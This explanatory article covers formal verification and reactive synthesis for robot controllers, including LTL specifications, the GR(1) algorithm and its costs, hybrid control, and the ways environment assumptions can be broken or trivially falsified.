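# Formal verification as assurance for autonomous agents: guaranteed plans and explanations of impossible tasks

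## What assurance can a user get before an autonomous agent starts a task?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system does what a precise statement of its task requires. Computer scientists developed it for circuits and programs, and since the 2000s roboticists have applied it to autonomous robots. In robotics it often takes the form of synthesis, in which a person states the task and an algorithm either constructs a controller (the program that picks the robot's next move) with a proof that it will achieve the task, or proves that no controller can.

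*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes a robot assistant in a small hospital that can detect where its user is, record video, and pick up and deliver objects. The user gives it two orders, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". Neither order looks wrong, and the robot can obey both most of the day, but it can't obey both when the user walks into the kitchen.

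If the robot starts without reporting the problem, the user learns of it at the kitchen door, perhaps while the robot is carrying something that a patient needs. A flat refusal is safer but wasteful, since the user may not intend to go near the kitchen. It would be more helpful for the robot to tell the user that it can do the job as long as the user stays out of the kitchen, and that otherwise one of the two orders must be dropped. Lignos and colleagues built their software around "failing fast", or reporting errors before execution. Producing such a report, and knowing that it is true, requires a precise statement of the task and an algorithm that can reason about it. Whether the user then acts sensibly on the report is a question of trust.

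### Trust and reliance

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) survey how designers can influence people's trust in machines in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*. They define an autonomous agent as one that acts on a goal, either its own or one somebody gave it, and has at least one capability from a list that includes planning and perception. This definition covers both a simple assembly-line robot and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They treat autonomy as delegation, in which the user gives the agent goals, constraints and stipulations and leaves the method to the agent. A user who wanted to follow every step of the agent's reasoning would gain little by delegating, so the user mainly needs to know whether the agent can carry out the task as intended, and needs to know much less about how. A specification is the part of that intention that somebody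 has written down precisely, here in logic. It sets out what the agent must do and what it may assume about its surroundings.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if nothing prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Israelsen and Ahmed call the resulting actions "trust-related behaviours": choosing which tasks to assign, accepting the agent's plan or asking for another, and switching off the autonomy to steer by hand.

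In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for two ways reliance can go wrong: misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is leaving its capabilities unused. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, which is probably more common, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In the hospital, a nurse who assumes that the robot will follow her anywhere risks misuse. If it once stops at the kitchen door without explanation and she carries everything herself from then on, that is disuse.

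Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Israelsen and Ahmed reasonably want designers to target users' behaviour rather than their attitudes. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a corresponding change in how they used the system. Behaviour is also easier to measure than attitudes. A test of calibrated trust should therefore check whether people's reliance on the agent matches what it can do.

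### Hard and soft assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish two meanings of "assurance" in this literature. A hard assurance is structured evidence, typically a formal proof, about whether a system works according to a specification fixed beforehand. It is meant for a certification authority, and users often can't relate to it at all. A soft assurance is a property or behaviour of the agent that designers intend to affect a user's trust. In their survey's running example, an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy through a road network while a pursuer hunts for it. If the vehicle tells its human supervisor how likely it is to escape, that message is a soft assurance.

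A soft assurance may lower a user's trust as well as raise it. A message that lowers trust is useful if it stops someone from giving the agent a task it can't do. But a message can only encourage users to act appropriately, so its effect is less reliable than the proof behind it.

Israelsen and Ahmed think a proof need not stay on the hard side of this line, because designers could in principle show formal results to users and interpret them. Their survey's main example is earlier work by Raman and colleagues on a robot that takes orders in structured natural language. If the orders are consistent and achievable, the software builds a controller that is correct by construction. Otherwise, the robot explains which orders will cause failure.

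*Synthesis for Robots*, a review of the field by Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), describes synthesis as an algorithm that takes a specification and a model of the robot and returns either a controller or a proof that the specification is infeasible. The algorithms are sound, which means that any controller they find is correct. Most are also complete, which means that they will find a controller if one exists. If a complete algorithm finishes without finding a controller, it has shown that none exists, at least for the model it was working with, which a programmer's failed attempts to write one cannot show.

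An infeasible specification also comes with a counterexample, a set of conditions under which the robot will fail, which software can turn into an explanation. This explanation is based on the same specification and computation that would have proved success, unlike a plausible reason someone comes up with after the robot has stopped.

An explanation of why a task is impossible is arguably a better soft assurance than a proof of success. A proof is long, and a nurse can do little with it except believe it. An explanation can point to two sentences she typed herself, and she can respond by dropping the ban, keeping out of the kitchen, or giving the job to somebody else. It may also keep her doubts narrow. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than the whole machine. A report that names the kitchen ban gives her reason to doubt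 one combination of orders, but not the robot's deliveries. This is what should happen in theory, but only experiments with users can settle whether explanations affect trust in the way designers want. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that the raw output of such tools is produced without regard to its effect on trust.

### Writing a task in linear temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of states. These statements are built from propositions, each of which is either true or false at each step. The environment controls some propositions, such as "the user is in the kitchen" and "an alarm is sounding", and the robot learns their values from its sensors. The robot controls the others, such as "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the camera is on". The order "Follow me" makes the robot's location, which the robot controls, depend on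 the user's location, which the environment controls.

Time runs in discrete steps and has no last step. Besides the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒), LTL has four temporal operators that matter here:

- ○φ, "next φ", is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
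- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true at a step if φ is true then or at some later step.
- □φ, "always φ", is true at a step if φ is true then and at every later step.

Only the operators "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Some authors write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □.

A few patterns cover a large share of what people ask robots to do. Most of the orders in the table come from Lignos and colleagues. The patrol order comes from conference slides by the roboticist Tumova, and the delivery order comes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues.

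| Pattern | Order | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Don't go to the lounge. | □ ¬lounge |
| Eventually | Go to the hallway. | ◇ hallway |
| Again and again | Patrol offices A and B. | □◇ A ∧ □◇ B |
| If–then | If you see an intruder, activate your camera. | □ (○intruder ⇒ ○camera) |
| Until | Deliver a package to office B or C, but not anywhere else. | ¬deliver U (deliver ∧ (B ∨ C)) |

In the patrol formula, □◇A means that at every step the robot is in office A or will visit it later, so it visits A infinitely often. Reversing the operators gives ◇□A, which means that the robot eventually enters A and stays there forever instead of patrolling. The patrol formula sets no time limit between visits, so a robot that visited office B once a year would satisfy it. An order such as "recharge at least every 10 minutes", another of Tumova's examples, needs an extension of the logic that adds time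 limits to the operators.

In the camera formula, "next" appears on both sides of the arrow, so the camera must be on in the same step that the sensor reports the intruder. Separate conditions govern the first step.

"Never" formulas are safety requirements, meaning that something bad must not happen. "Eventually" and "again and again" formulas are liveness requirements, meaning that something good must happen, once or repeatedly. A safety requirement is violated at a specific step. If the robot enters the forbidden lounge at step 412, nothing it does later can undo that. A violation of these liveness requirements can't be tied to a step, because after any finite wait the robot might still make the required visit. No finite test run can show that a patrol will continue forever, which is one reason to want a proof.

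Actual tools write some of these orders less directly. The software of Lignos and colleagues uses a restricted fragment of LTL because synthesis takes much less computation there. In this fragment, a goal has to hold again and again, but "Go to the hallway" should only have to hold once. The software therefore adds a proposition, memory, that records the visit. It starts out false, and the formula □(○memory ⇔ (memory ∨ ○hallway)), where ⇔ means "exactly when", makes it true when the robot enters the hallway and keeps it true from then on. The goal is then □◇memory, which the robot meets with a single visit. In plain LTL, "Don't go to the hallway" is the negation of ◇hallway, but negating the new goal doesn't give the ban the user intended, so the software needs a separate rule that turns negative orders into safety requirements.

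The whole specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to the robot's guarantees. It is true if the robot keeps its guarantees or if the environment breaks the assumptions. Without any assumptions, the two hospital orders are unrealizable, because no controller can satisfy them if the user goes into the kitchen and stays there. If we assume that the user never enters the kitchen, a controller exists. Both results depend on whether the user stays out of the kitchen, and the user needs to be told this in either case.

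### Checking a plan and constructing one

Model checking tests whether every possible run of an existing plan or program satisfies a specification written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The standard method builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification, then searches for a run of the program that the automaton accepts. Such a run is a counterexample. If none exists, the program is correct with respect to the specification.

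Synthesis starts without a program and checks whether any strategy can satisfy the formula whatever the environment does within the assumptions. If one exists, synthesis constructs it. A strategy is a rule that picks the robot's move based on what its sensors report. The robot needs such a rule to follow a person whose route nobody knows in advance, because no fixed list of moves will do it. When the surroundings don't change, a fixed sequence of actions is enough, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues treat that as a separate, simpler kind of synthesis.

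Suppose a programmer writes a controller that follows the user through the whole hospital but waits outside the kitchen. A model checker will produce a run in which the user goes in and never comes out, so the robot stops following. If the programmer then writes a controller that enters the kitchen, the checker will produce a run that breaks the ban. Each result shows that one program fails, but not whether a different program could succeed. Failed synthesis rules out every controller at once, so the user learns before the task starts that the problem lies in the orders or in the assumptions that came with them. For full LTL, however, synthesis is computationally much harder than model checking.

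### From circuits to robots

The problem allowed for a negative answer from the beginning. At a summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell in 1957, the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a requirement, written in a suitable logical language, and finds a circuit that satisfies it. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) quotes the alternative that Church gave in parentheses: "to determine that there is no such circuit". Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for one rich class of specifications. Thomas recounts that automata theorists went on studying it for decades, in recent years mainly through infinite games. In these games, one player supplies the input bit by bit, the other answers with output, and a correct circuit is a winning strategy for the second player. The hospital example has the same structure, with the user supplying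 the input and the robot the output.

Temporal logic came from work on checking programs. When Pnueli (1977) wrote *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, correctness proofs mostly dealt with programs that start, compute a result and halt. He pointed out that an operating system normally doesn't halt, and should keep responding properly to every request indefinitely. He reduced correctness to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality means that one situation is guaranteed to follow another sooner or later. In today's notation, his operating system should satisfy □(request ⇒ ◇grant). His general model consists only of a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and some initial states. He remarked in passing that it also fits programs that drive robots, though his own examples were ordinary software.

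Roboticists took up the idea about thirty years later. The main obstacle had been that synthesis for full LTL takes a prohibitive amount of computation. In 2006, Piterman and colleagues published an efficient algorithm for a useful fragment of LTL. In *Where's Waldo?* (2007), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas composed controllers for robots whose tasks depend on what their sensors detect, such as search and rescue. They extended this approach in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009). Their framework takes a model of the robot, a task in a fragment of LTL and a class of admissible environments, and generates a controller guaranteed to carry out the task in all of those environments. The system of Lignos and colleagues also lets users give orders in ordinary English. It translates the orders into formulas and, when synthesis fails, shows which sentences produced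 the formulas responsible.

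## How does synthesis produce a plan with a proof?

Reactive synthesis treats a task as an infinite game between the robot and its environment, of the kind that grew out of Church's problem, and works out which of them can win. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values within the limits of the assumptions, then the robot reads them and chooses where to go and what to do. The robot wins if the infinite sequence of states satisfies the specification.

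Synthesis treats the nurse in the hospital as an opponent, even though she isn't trying to defeat her robot, because a guarantee that holds against the worst permitted behaviour also holds against ordinary behaviour. This makes the results conservative. If one very unlikely route through the hospital would defeat every controller, synthesis reports that the task cannot be guaranteed, even if the nurse would never have taken that route. She can rule it out only by writing an assumption that excludes it.

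### Specifications in GR(1) form

The fragment of LTL that roboticists took over from Piterman and colleagues has the name GR(1), for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions to guarantees, and each side consists of initial conditions, safety requirements and liveness requirements:

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) ⇒ (θᵣ ∧ □ρᵣ ∧ □◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

The subscript e stands for the environment and r for the robot. θ describes the permitted starting states, and ρ the permitted moves from one step to the next. The environment must make the conditions a₁ to aₘ true again and again, and g₁ to gₙ are the robot's goals. Only ρ may refer to the next step.

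In their 2009 paper, Kress-Gazit and colleagues write such a specification for a robot that searches a workspace of 12 regions for a target called Nemo. If the robot finds Nemo, it should stay and film him, and if he disappears, it should resume the search.

| Part | Assumed about the environment | Required of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The robot doesn't see Nemo at the start. | It starts in region 1, 2 or 3 with its camera off. |
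| Safety | The Nemo sensor can change only while the robot is in region 1, 3, 5 or 8. | It moves only between adjacent regions. If it sees Nemo, it stays put with the camera on; otherwise the camera is off. |
| Liveness | Nothing. | For each of regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, again and again, it is either in that region or seeing Nemo. |

The specification doesn't assume that Nemo is there at all. If he never turns up, the robot satisfies it by searching forever.

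GR(1) can express many requirements that aren't originally written in its form. Pnueli's requirement that an operating system eventually grant every request, □(request ⇒ ◇grant), is one example. A designer can add a proposition, pending, that becomes true when a request arrives without a grant and false when the grant comes, and then require □◇¬pending. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes general versions of this technique, in which extra propositions keep track of the relevant past. According to *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), GR(1) covers most of the specification patterns in a well-known catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues. But Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that it cannot require ◇□φ, "eventually always φ".

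Read literally, the implication also has a loophole, which Bloem and colleagues illustrate with an example that amounts to two switches. The environment is assumed to keep its switch on, and the two switches are assumed to match again and again. The robot must keep its switch matched to the environment's and must turn it off again and again. No robot can do both while the environment's switch stays on. But if the robot never matches the switches, the assumption about matching is false, so the whole implication is true.

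Bloem and colleagues recommend a stricter reading, in which the robot must obey its own safety requirements for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions. The switch task has no controller under that reading. This answer is more useful because a user would want to know that the robot could "succeed" only by breaking its own rules.

### A game with four states

Suppose two rooms, A and B, share a door that the environment controls. The robot starts in A and must visit both rooms again and again. The game has four states: A-open, A-closed, B-open and B-closed. In each round, the environment first sets the door to open or closed. The robot can then stay in its room or, if the door is open, cross to the other.

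The algorithm's basic operation takes a set of states T and finds its predecessors, Pre(T), which are the states from which the robot can force the next step into T. A state is in Pre(T) if, for every sensor reading the assumptions allow the environment to produce next, the robot has at least one permitted move that leads into T. A state is therefore never in Pre(T) if one of those readings would leave the robot with no permitted move.

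In the two-room game, a state in room A is in Pre(T) if T contains A-closed and at least one of A-open and B-open. T must contain A-closed because the robot stays in room A if the door is closed. Either A-open or B-open is enough because the robot can choose between them if the door is open. For a state in room B, the condition is the same with B-closed in place of A-closed. The door's current position makes no difference, since the environment resets it before the robot moves.

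For example, let T consist of A-open and A-closed. Then Pre(T) is T itself. A robot in room A can stay there, but one in room B can't guarantee that it will reach A at the next step, because the environment may shut the door.

### Three nested fixpoints

The algorithm applies Pre repeatedly until the sets stop changing. A set that an operation leaves unchanged is a fixpoint of that operation. Starting from the empty set and adding states gives the least fixpoint, written μ, and starting from the set of all states and removing states gives the greatest, written ν. Both processes end if the number of states is finite.

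For one assumption □◇a and one goal □◇g, *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) gives the set of winning states as

νZ. μY. νX. (g ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬a ∩ Pre(X))

where g stands for the states in which g is true and ¬a for those in which a is false. The three terms joined by ∪ correspond to three things that a winning robot can be doing. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes them as satisfying the goal, moving closer to it, and waiting for the environment to make a true, possibly forever.

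Z is the set of states that might still be winning. It starts with every state and shrinks. A state where g is true counts as a success only if the robot can force the next state to be in Z, because the robot must be able to reach the goal again later.

Y is the set of states from which the robot is already known to make progress towards such a success. It starts empty and grows outwards from the goal in stages, so every state in it is a finite number of stages away.

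X contains the waiting states, where a is false and the robot can ensure that it either stays in X or makes progress. The robot may wait there forever, but only if a stays false forever, in which case the environment has broken the assumption.

With several goals, the robot pursues them in rotation, and with several assumptions, it may wait on any of them. Bloem and colleagues print a short program for the general case, which works as follows:

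1. Put all states in Z.
2. Take the first goal g and make Y empty.
3. Let S contain the states of Pre(Z) where g is true, together with all states of Pre(Y).
4. For each assumption a, start X at Z. Keep replacing X with S plus the states of Pre(X) where a is false, until X stops changing. Then replace Y with the union of the resulting sets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Y stops changing. Replace Z with Y, and go back to step 2 for the next goal.
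6. After the last goal, start again with the first, keeping the new Z. Stop when a complete pass through the goals leaves Z unchanged.

The final Z is the winning region, the set of all states from which the robot has a winning strategy.

### The two rooms, with and without an assumption

In the version with no assumption about the door, there is nothing to wait for, so step 4 sets Y equal to S.

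Z starts with all four states. For the goal of visiting A, S contains A-open and A-closed, and these become Y. Pre of this set adds nothing, because a robot in B can't force its way through the door, so Z shrinks to A-open and A-closed. For the goal of visiting B, S contains the states in room B from which the robot can force the next step into Z. There are none, for the same reason, so Y stays empty and Z becomes empty. A second pass changes nothing. None of the four states is winning, because the environment can keep the door shut forever and the robot then never leaves the room it is in.

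Now assume □◇open, meaning that the door is open infinitely often. For the goal of visiting A, S again starts as A-open and A-closed, but the robot may now also wait in states where the door is closed. X starts with all four states. The first replacement removes only B-open, leaving the two states of S and B-closed. Pre of these three states is all four states, so the second replacement gives the same three and X has settled.

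B-closed belongs in this set because the robot can't lose from there. If the door stays shut, the robot waits, and if the door opens, it crosses to A-open. B-open is added in the next round of Y because the robot can move to A-open if the door stays open, or stay in B and reach B-closed if the door shuts, and Y already contains both states. The goal of visiting B works the same way with the rooms swapped.

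| Goal | Round | S | Y after waiting states join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 1 | A-open, A-closed | A-open, A-closed, B-closed |
| Visit A | 2 | all four | all four |
| Visit B | 1 | B-open, B-closed | B-open, B-closed, A-closed |
| Visit B | 2 | all four | all four |

Z still contains all four states after a complete pass, so the algorithm stops, and all four are winning. A single assumption, that the door will never be shut for good, has changed the answer from "impossible everywhere" to "possible from anywhere". The assumption is weak because it doesn't specify when the door will open or how long it will stay open.

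A plan is guaranteed only if the robot starts inside the winning region. Suppose the robot only has to visit B again and again, with no assumption about the door. The winning region is then B-open and B-closed, since a robot already in B can stay there. But this robot starts in A, and the environment can keep it there, so the specification is unrealizable. Bloem and colleagues require that, for every initial sensor reading the assumptions permit, the robot has a permitted initial choice that puts the game in a winning state. The two-room game with □◇open meets this condition because both possible starting states, A-open and A-closed, are winning.

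### Reading off the controller

The algorithm keeps every intermediate version of Y and X, and the controller comes straight out of them. It needs one piece of memory, a counter that records which goal the robot is pursuing. In each state it follows one of three rules:

- If the current goal is true, make any permitted move that stays in the winning region, and set the counter to the next goal.
- If the robot can move to a state that entered Y in an earlier round, do so.
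- Otherwise, stay within the waiting set X.

A robot in room B that is pursuing A therefore waits while the door is shut and crosses as soon as it opens. Once in A, it starts pursuing B. The rules allow a robot that has just reached its goal to cross back at once or stay for a round. In this example, a controller without memory that crosses whenever the door is open would do just as well. Synthesis guarantees a correct controller, but not necessarily the simplest one. Bloem and colleagues add a separate procedure that merges redundant states.

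The same records also show that the controller is correct. Suppose the environment satisfies the assumptions. The robot makes only permitted moves, so it never violates a safety requirement. While it pursues a goal, each move either takes it to an earlier round of Y or keeps it waiting. It can't move to earlier rounds forever, because there are only finitely many. It can't wait forever either, because then some condition aᵢ would stay false from that point on, contrary to the assumptions. So it reaches the goal and turns to the next one. The same argument applies each time, so it achieves every goal infinitely often.

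Nobody has to test or verify the controller against this specification afterwards. As Pnueli (2006) asked in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?" Anyone who distrusts the synthesis software can still check its output one state at a time, by confirming that each move respects the order of the rounds.

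A negative answer is equally certain. Bloem and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the final Z contains every winning state, so if the robot's starting state is not in Z, no controller can win from it. From any state outside Z, the environment has its own winning strategy, called a counterstrategy.

### What the computation costs

Deciding whether a controller exists for a specification in full LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. This means the worst-case running time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula, and no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. At n = 5, that expression is over four billion. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic, and each step can cause an exponential increase in size.

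GR(1) avoids both translations because the user supplies the specification in a form that already describes a game. With n goals, m assumptions and |Σ| states, Bloem and colleagues solve the game in O(nm|Σ|²) symbolic steps, each of which computes Pre for a whole set of states. The bound is quadratic in |Σ| rather than cubic because each inner fixpoint computation restarts from an earlier approximation instead of from scratch. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) still presents this as the classical algorithm, with the same improvement.

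The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but each additional proposition can double that number, so the way a specification is written can matter as much as the difficulty of the task. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' largest example, a robot with three sensors and three actions herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. With one proposition per region, there would be 41 propositions and about 2.2 trillion truth assignments, nearly all of which would put the robot in several places at once or in none. They instead numbered the regions in binary, which takes only six propositions and reduces the total to 12 propositions and 4,096 assignments.

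Actual running times vary a lot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues reported in 2009 that an ordinary desktop computer needed a few seconds for a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour for one with 50,000. Bloem and colleagues tested the algorithm on an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices on a chip may use a shared connection. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than one designed by hand.

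Computing the winning region took only a small fraction of that time, and constructing the strategy took most of it. One hardware case study isn't enough to establish that the same holds for robots, but if it does, a user could learn whether a task is possible long before the controller is ready.

*Efficient reactive controller synthesis for a fragment of linear temporal logic* describes another fragment that requires less computation, this one for robot motion planning. It reports a doubly exponential improvement over standard LTL by computing directly on the model of the robot instead of on an automaton built from the formula.

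Repeating Pre may go on forever when the state includes quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as an exact position or an unbounded count. *GenSys* (2021) presents a solver for such games whose basic procedure starts from the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the controller can't stay safe. If the procedure stops, the resulting region contains exactly the winning states. But it may never stop, leaving the user with neither a controller nor a proof that none exists.

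### Planning without an opponent

If the door between the two rooms is always open, nothing can block the robot, so planning is a search for a path. A planner translates the task into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of states that satisfy the task. It then builds a product automaton, a graph in which each node pairs a robot location with a state of the task automaton. A plan is a path that reaches an accepting node and then returns to it. The robot follows the path to that node once, then repeats the loop forever. In the two rooms, the loop is A, B, A. If the graph contains no such path, the task is impossible on that map.

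A model checker can do this search. Given the claim that no run of the robot satisfies the task, it returns a counterexample if one exists, and that counterexample is the plan. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used model checking tools to generate plans, then translated them into continuous motion that satisfies the same formula.

Searching for a path takes less computation than solving a game, partly because the automaton doesn't have to be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible transitions for the same input, and the right one may depend on what happens later in the run. When the robot controls everything, the planner can choose a transition and then a future that suits it. In a game, the opponent can respond with moves that make that transition the wrong one, so the standard method for full LTL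 games has to make the automaton deterministic, which causes one of the method's two exponential increases.

Some planners use path search even when the surroundings may change, and correct the plan along the way. *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces*, by Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, describes a method that makes a preliminary plan from what the robot initially knows, then updates the model and revises the plan as the robot gathers information. This suits places that haven't been fully mapped, but the guarantee at the start is weaker because it depends on the initial map being correct. If the plan relies on a door that turns out to be permanently locked, the robot will discover this only when it reaches the door. Reactive synthesis would have reported the problem beforehand, unless the user had assumed that the door would open.

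### From the controller to a moving robot

Solving the game produces a controller that is a finite automaton. It can specify that the robot should go from region 3 to region 12, but a motor needs a speed and a direction at every moment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore use a hybrid controller, which combines the discrete automaton with continuous control of the motion.

The method divides the robot's workspace into convex polygons and gives each one a proposition that is true when the robot is inside it. For each pair of neighbouring polygons, a small motion controller drives the robot from any point in one into the other without entering a third. One way to build such a controller is to map the polygon onto a disk and solve Laplace's equation there. The solution slopes down towards the exit, so the robot only has to go downhill. If every discrete move in the automaton corresponds to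 a motion that is sure to succeed, the continuous path passes through the regions in the order the automaton prescribes, and the proof about the automaton also holds for the robot's motion.

The hybrid controller repeatedly reads the sensors, looks up the next state of the automaton and activates the matching motion controller. When the robot enters the new region, the automaton advances and the robot's actions, such as filming, switch on or off. An earlier version from 2007 read the sensors only when the robot entered a new region, but this one can change course while the robot is still crossing a region. Actions may still not change until the robot reaches the next region. If the robot is in neither the old region nor the new one, perhaps because someone has picked it up, execution stops with an error.

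The method works for more than one kind of robot. For a vehicle that steers like a car and can't move sideways, a designer can substitute suitable motion controllers and keep the same guarantee, as long as those controllers take the vehicle from region to region.

The LTLMoP toolkit combines these steps in one program. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) describes its parser, which translates English sentences from a defined grammar into LTL. Slides by the same researchers, *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors*, show the remaining steps. The toolkit builds an automaton and then a hybrid controller, which can run a physical robot or a simulation. If synthesis fails, the user gets feedback, changes the specification and tries again.

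Kress-Gazit and colleagues made such a correction to the herding robot's rules. Under the original rules, the robot had to start herding a cat whenever it saw one, unless it was already herding a mouse. It also had to herd any dog it saw, unless it was already herding a cat, and could never herd a dog and a cat together. These rules conflict if a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, and synthesis produced no controller until they added an exception for dogs to the rule about cats. A programmer writing the controller by hand might well have missed that case until the robot encountered a dog and a cat at once.

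Maoz and Ringert built a Lego forklift whose controller comes from a specification in Spectra, their language for GR(1) synthesis. Steps in the logic are instantaneous, but raising the fork takes time, so they gave the controller an extra input that reports when the lift motor has finished and added an assumption that this report always arrives eventually. When they ran an early version of the controller on the robot, it commanded the fork to lift cargo when it had already lifted some. No requirement in the specification forbade this, and the attempt destroyed the lifting mechanism.

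## What does the proof leave unproved?

Even if a specification contains every rule the user cares about, including the one missing from the forklift's specification, the guarantee is still conditional. The robot will do its task if the environment behaves as assumed, each proposition matches what is happening, and the software that turns the proven plan into motor commands works.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

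Suppose the nurse has agreed to stay out of the kitchen, and synthesis has built the robot's controller on that assumption. If she goes in, the specification is satisfied whatever the robot does next, because it is an implication whose premise is now false. The robot might stop following her or drive into the kitchen itself.

Even the strict reading protects the nurse only until the violation. Maoz and Ringert write this part of the formula, leaving aside the starting conditions, as □(Hρₑ ⇒ ρᵣ), where H means "at every step so far". Once the environment has broken a rule, Hρₑ stays false forever, so the guarantee doesn't return even if the nurse leaves the kitchen a minute later and never goes back.

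The controller may have no next move when a sensor reading violates the designer's assumptions, because synthesis only has to build responses to readings that the assumptions permit. If glare sets off the Nemo sensor in region 7, where the designer assumed its reading couldn't change, the automaton need not contain a transition for that reading.

A broken liveness assumption does less damage but is harder to notice. If the door between the two rooms jams, the robot waits beside it without breaking any rule, and no monitor can ever establish that the assumption has failed.

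### Controllers that make the assumptions false

A controller can also satisfy the formula by preventing the environment from meeting the designer's assumptions. In a version of the two-room example with a buzzer, the door can be open only at a step right after the robot has pressed the buzzer. The robot must still visit both rooms again and again, and the designer still assumes □◇open. If the robot never presses the buzzer, the door stays shut and the assumption is false, so the robot wins the game without leaving room A.

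The robot has broken none of its own safety rules, so the strict reading allows this. The synthesis algorithm treats this robot and a useful one alike, because both are waiting for the door to open and both are in the waiting set X.

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an even smaller case, in which the designer assumes that one of the system's own outputs will eventually be high. The system can satisfy any specification by keeping that output low forever, which makes the assumption false. The paper therefore requires that the environment have a way to fulfill the assumption, so that the system can't trivially violate it.

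Maoz and Ringert devised a test for this defect. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), the test removes all of the robot's requirements and gives it one goal that can never be true, so the robot can win only by making the environment break an assumption. If it can win from any state the environment can reach, the specification is not "well-separated". The test reuses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm and can also report which assumptions are responsible. In the buzzer example, these are □◇open and the rule that ties the door to the buzzer.

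One repair is to assume □◇(¬buzz ∨ open). The environment can always satisfy this assumption by opening the door after every press, and a robot that holds the buzzer down will eventually get through. But if the robot has to release the buzzer between attempts, the gaps satisfy the assumption even if the door never opens.

A designer might add a proposition, asked, that becomes true when the robot presses the buzzer and stays true until the door opens. The assumption becomes □◇(¬asked ∨ open), and the gaps no longer count. But this brings back the original defect. The robot can press once and, if the door stays shut, never press again. Then asked remains true, the door can't open, and the robot no longer has to visit room B.

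Conner and colleagues found this failure in controllers that their own software had generated. The software builds supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action when the previous one reports success or failure. Since an action might fail every time, the designer has to address retries in the specification. In one simulated delivery task, the specification assumed that pending actions would eventually be completed, and a flag recorded which ones were pending. The synthesizer found a winning strategy, but in part of it the robot never tries to move again, even though a move is still pending. It cycles through three states, repeatedly trying to put an item down, and can never finish the task.

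Conner and colleagues prefer an alternative that puts the condition on the robot's side, requiring it, again and again, to either reach its goal or meet with a failure. This needs no promise about retries that the robot could sabotage. It guarantees that the robot will reach its goal if only finitely many failures occur. They made six comparisons in four domains, including a coffee maker and a quadcopter. Within their computing limits, only this version, without the flag, produced executable controllers in all six under both of the encodings they tried.

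They also audit each finished controller for deadlocks and for regions from which it can't reach the goal, and their software won't build an executable from a controller that fails. The audit checks for progress that the specification didn't guarantee. But a controller can pass if its cycles have an exit towards the goal, even if nothing forces the robot to take it.

Other researchers deal with the problem during synthesis. Environmentally-friendly GR(1) synthesis searches for controllers that always leave the environment able to satisfy its assumptions.

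### Preparing for violations

None of this helps when the nurse walks into the kitchen. One remedy is to assume less. In Conner and colleagues' quadcopter specification, the environment can report that an action has failed, and the specification sets out what the supervisor does next. If the drone is in the air and can't complete its planned path, it makes a recovery landing. If a step fails before take-off, the mission ends. During real flights, the drone's position tracking sometimes dropped out, and the supervisor followed the failure branch that the audit had covered. The researchers present these flights as qualitative evidence, without a measured success rate.

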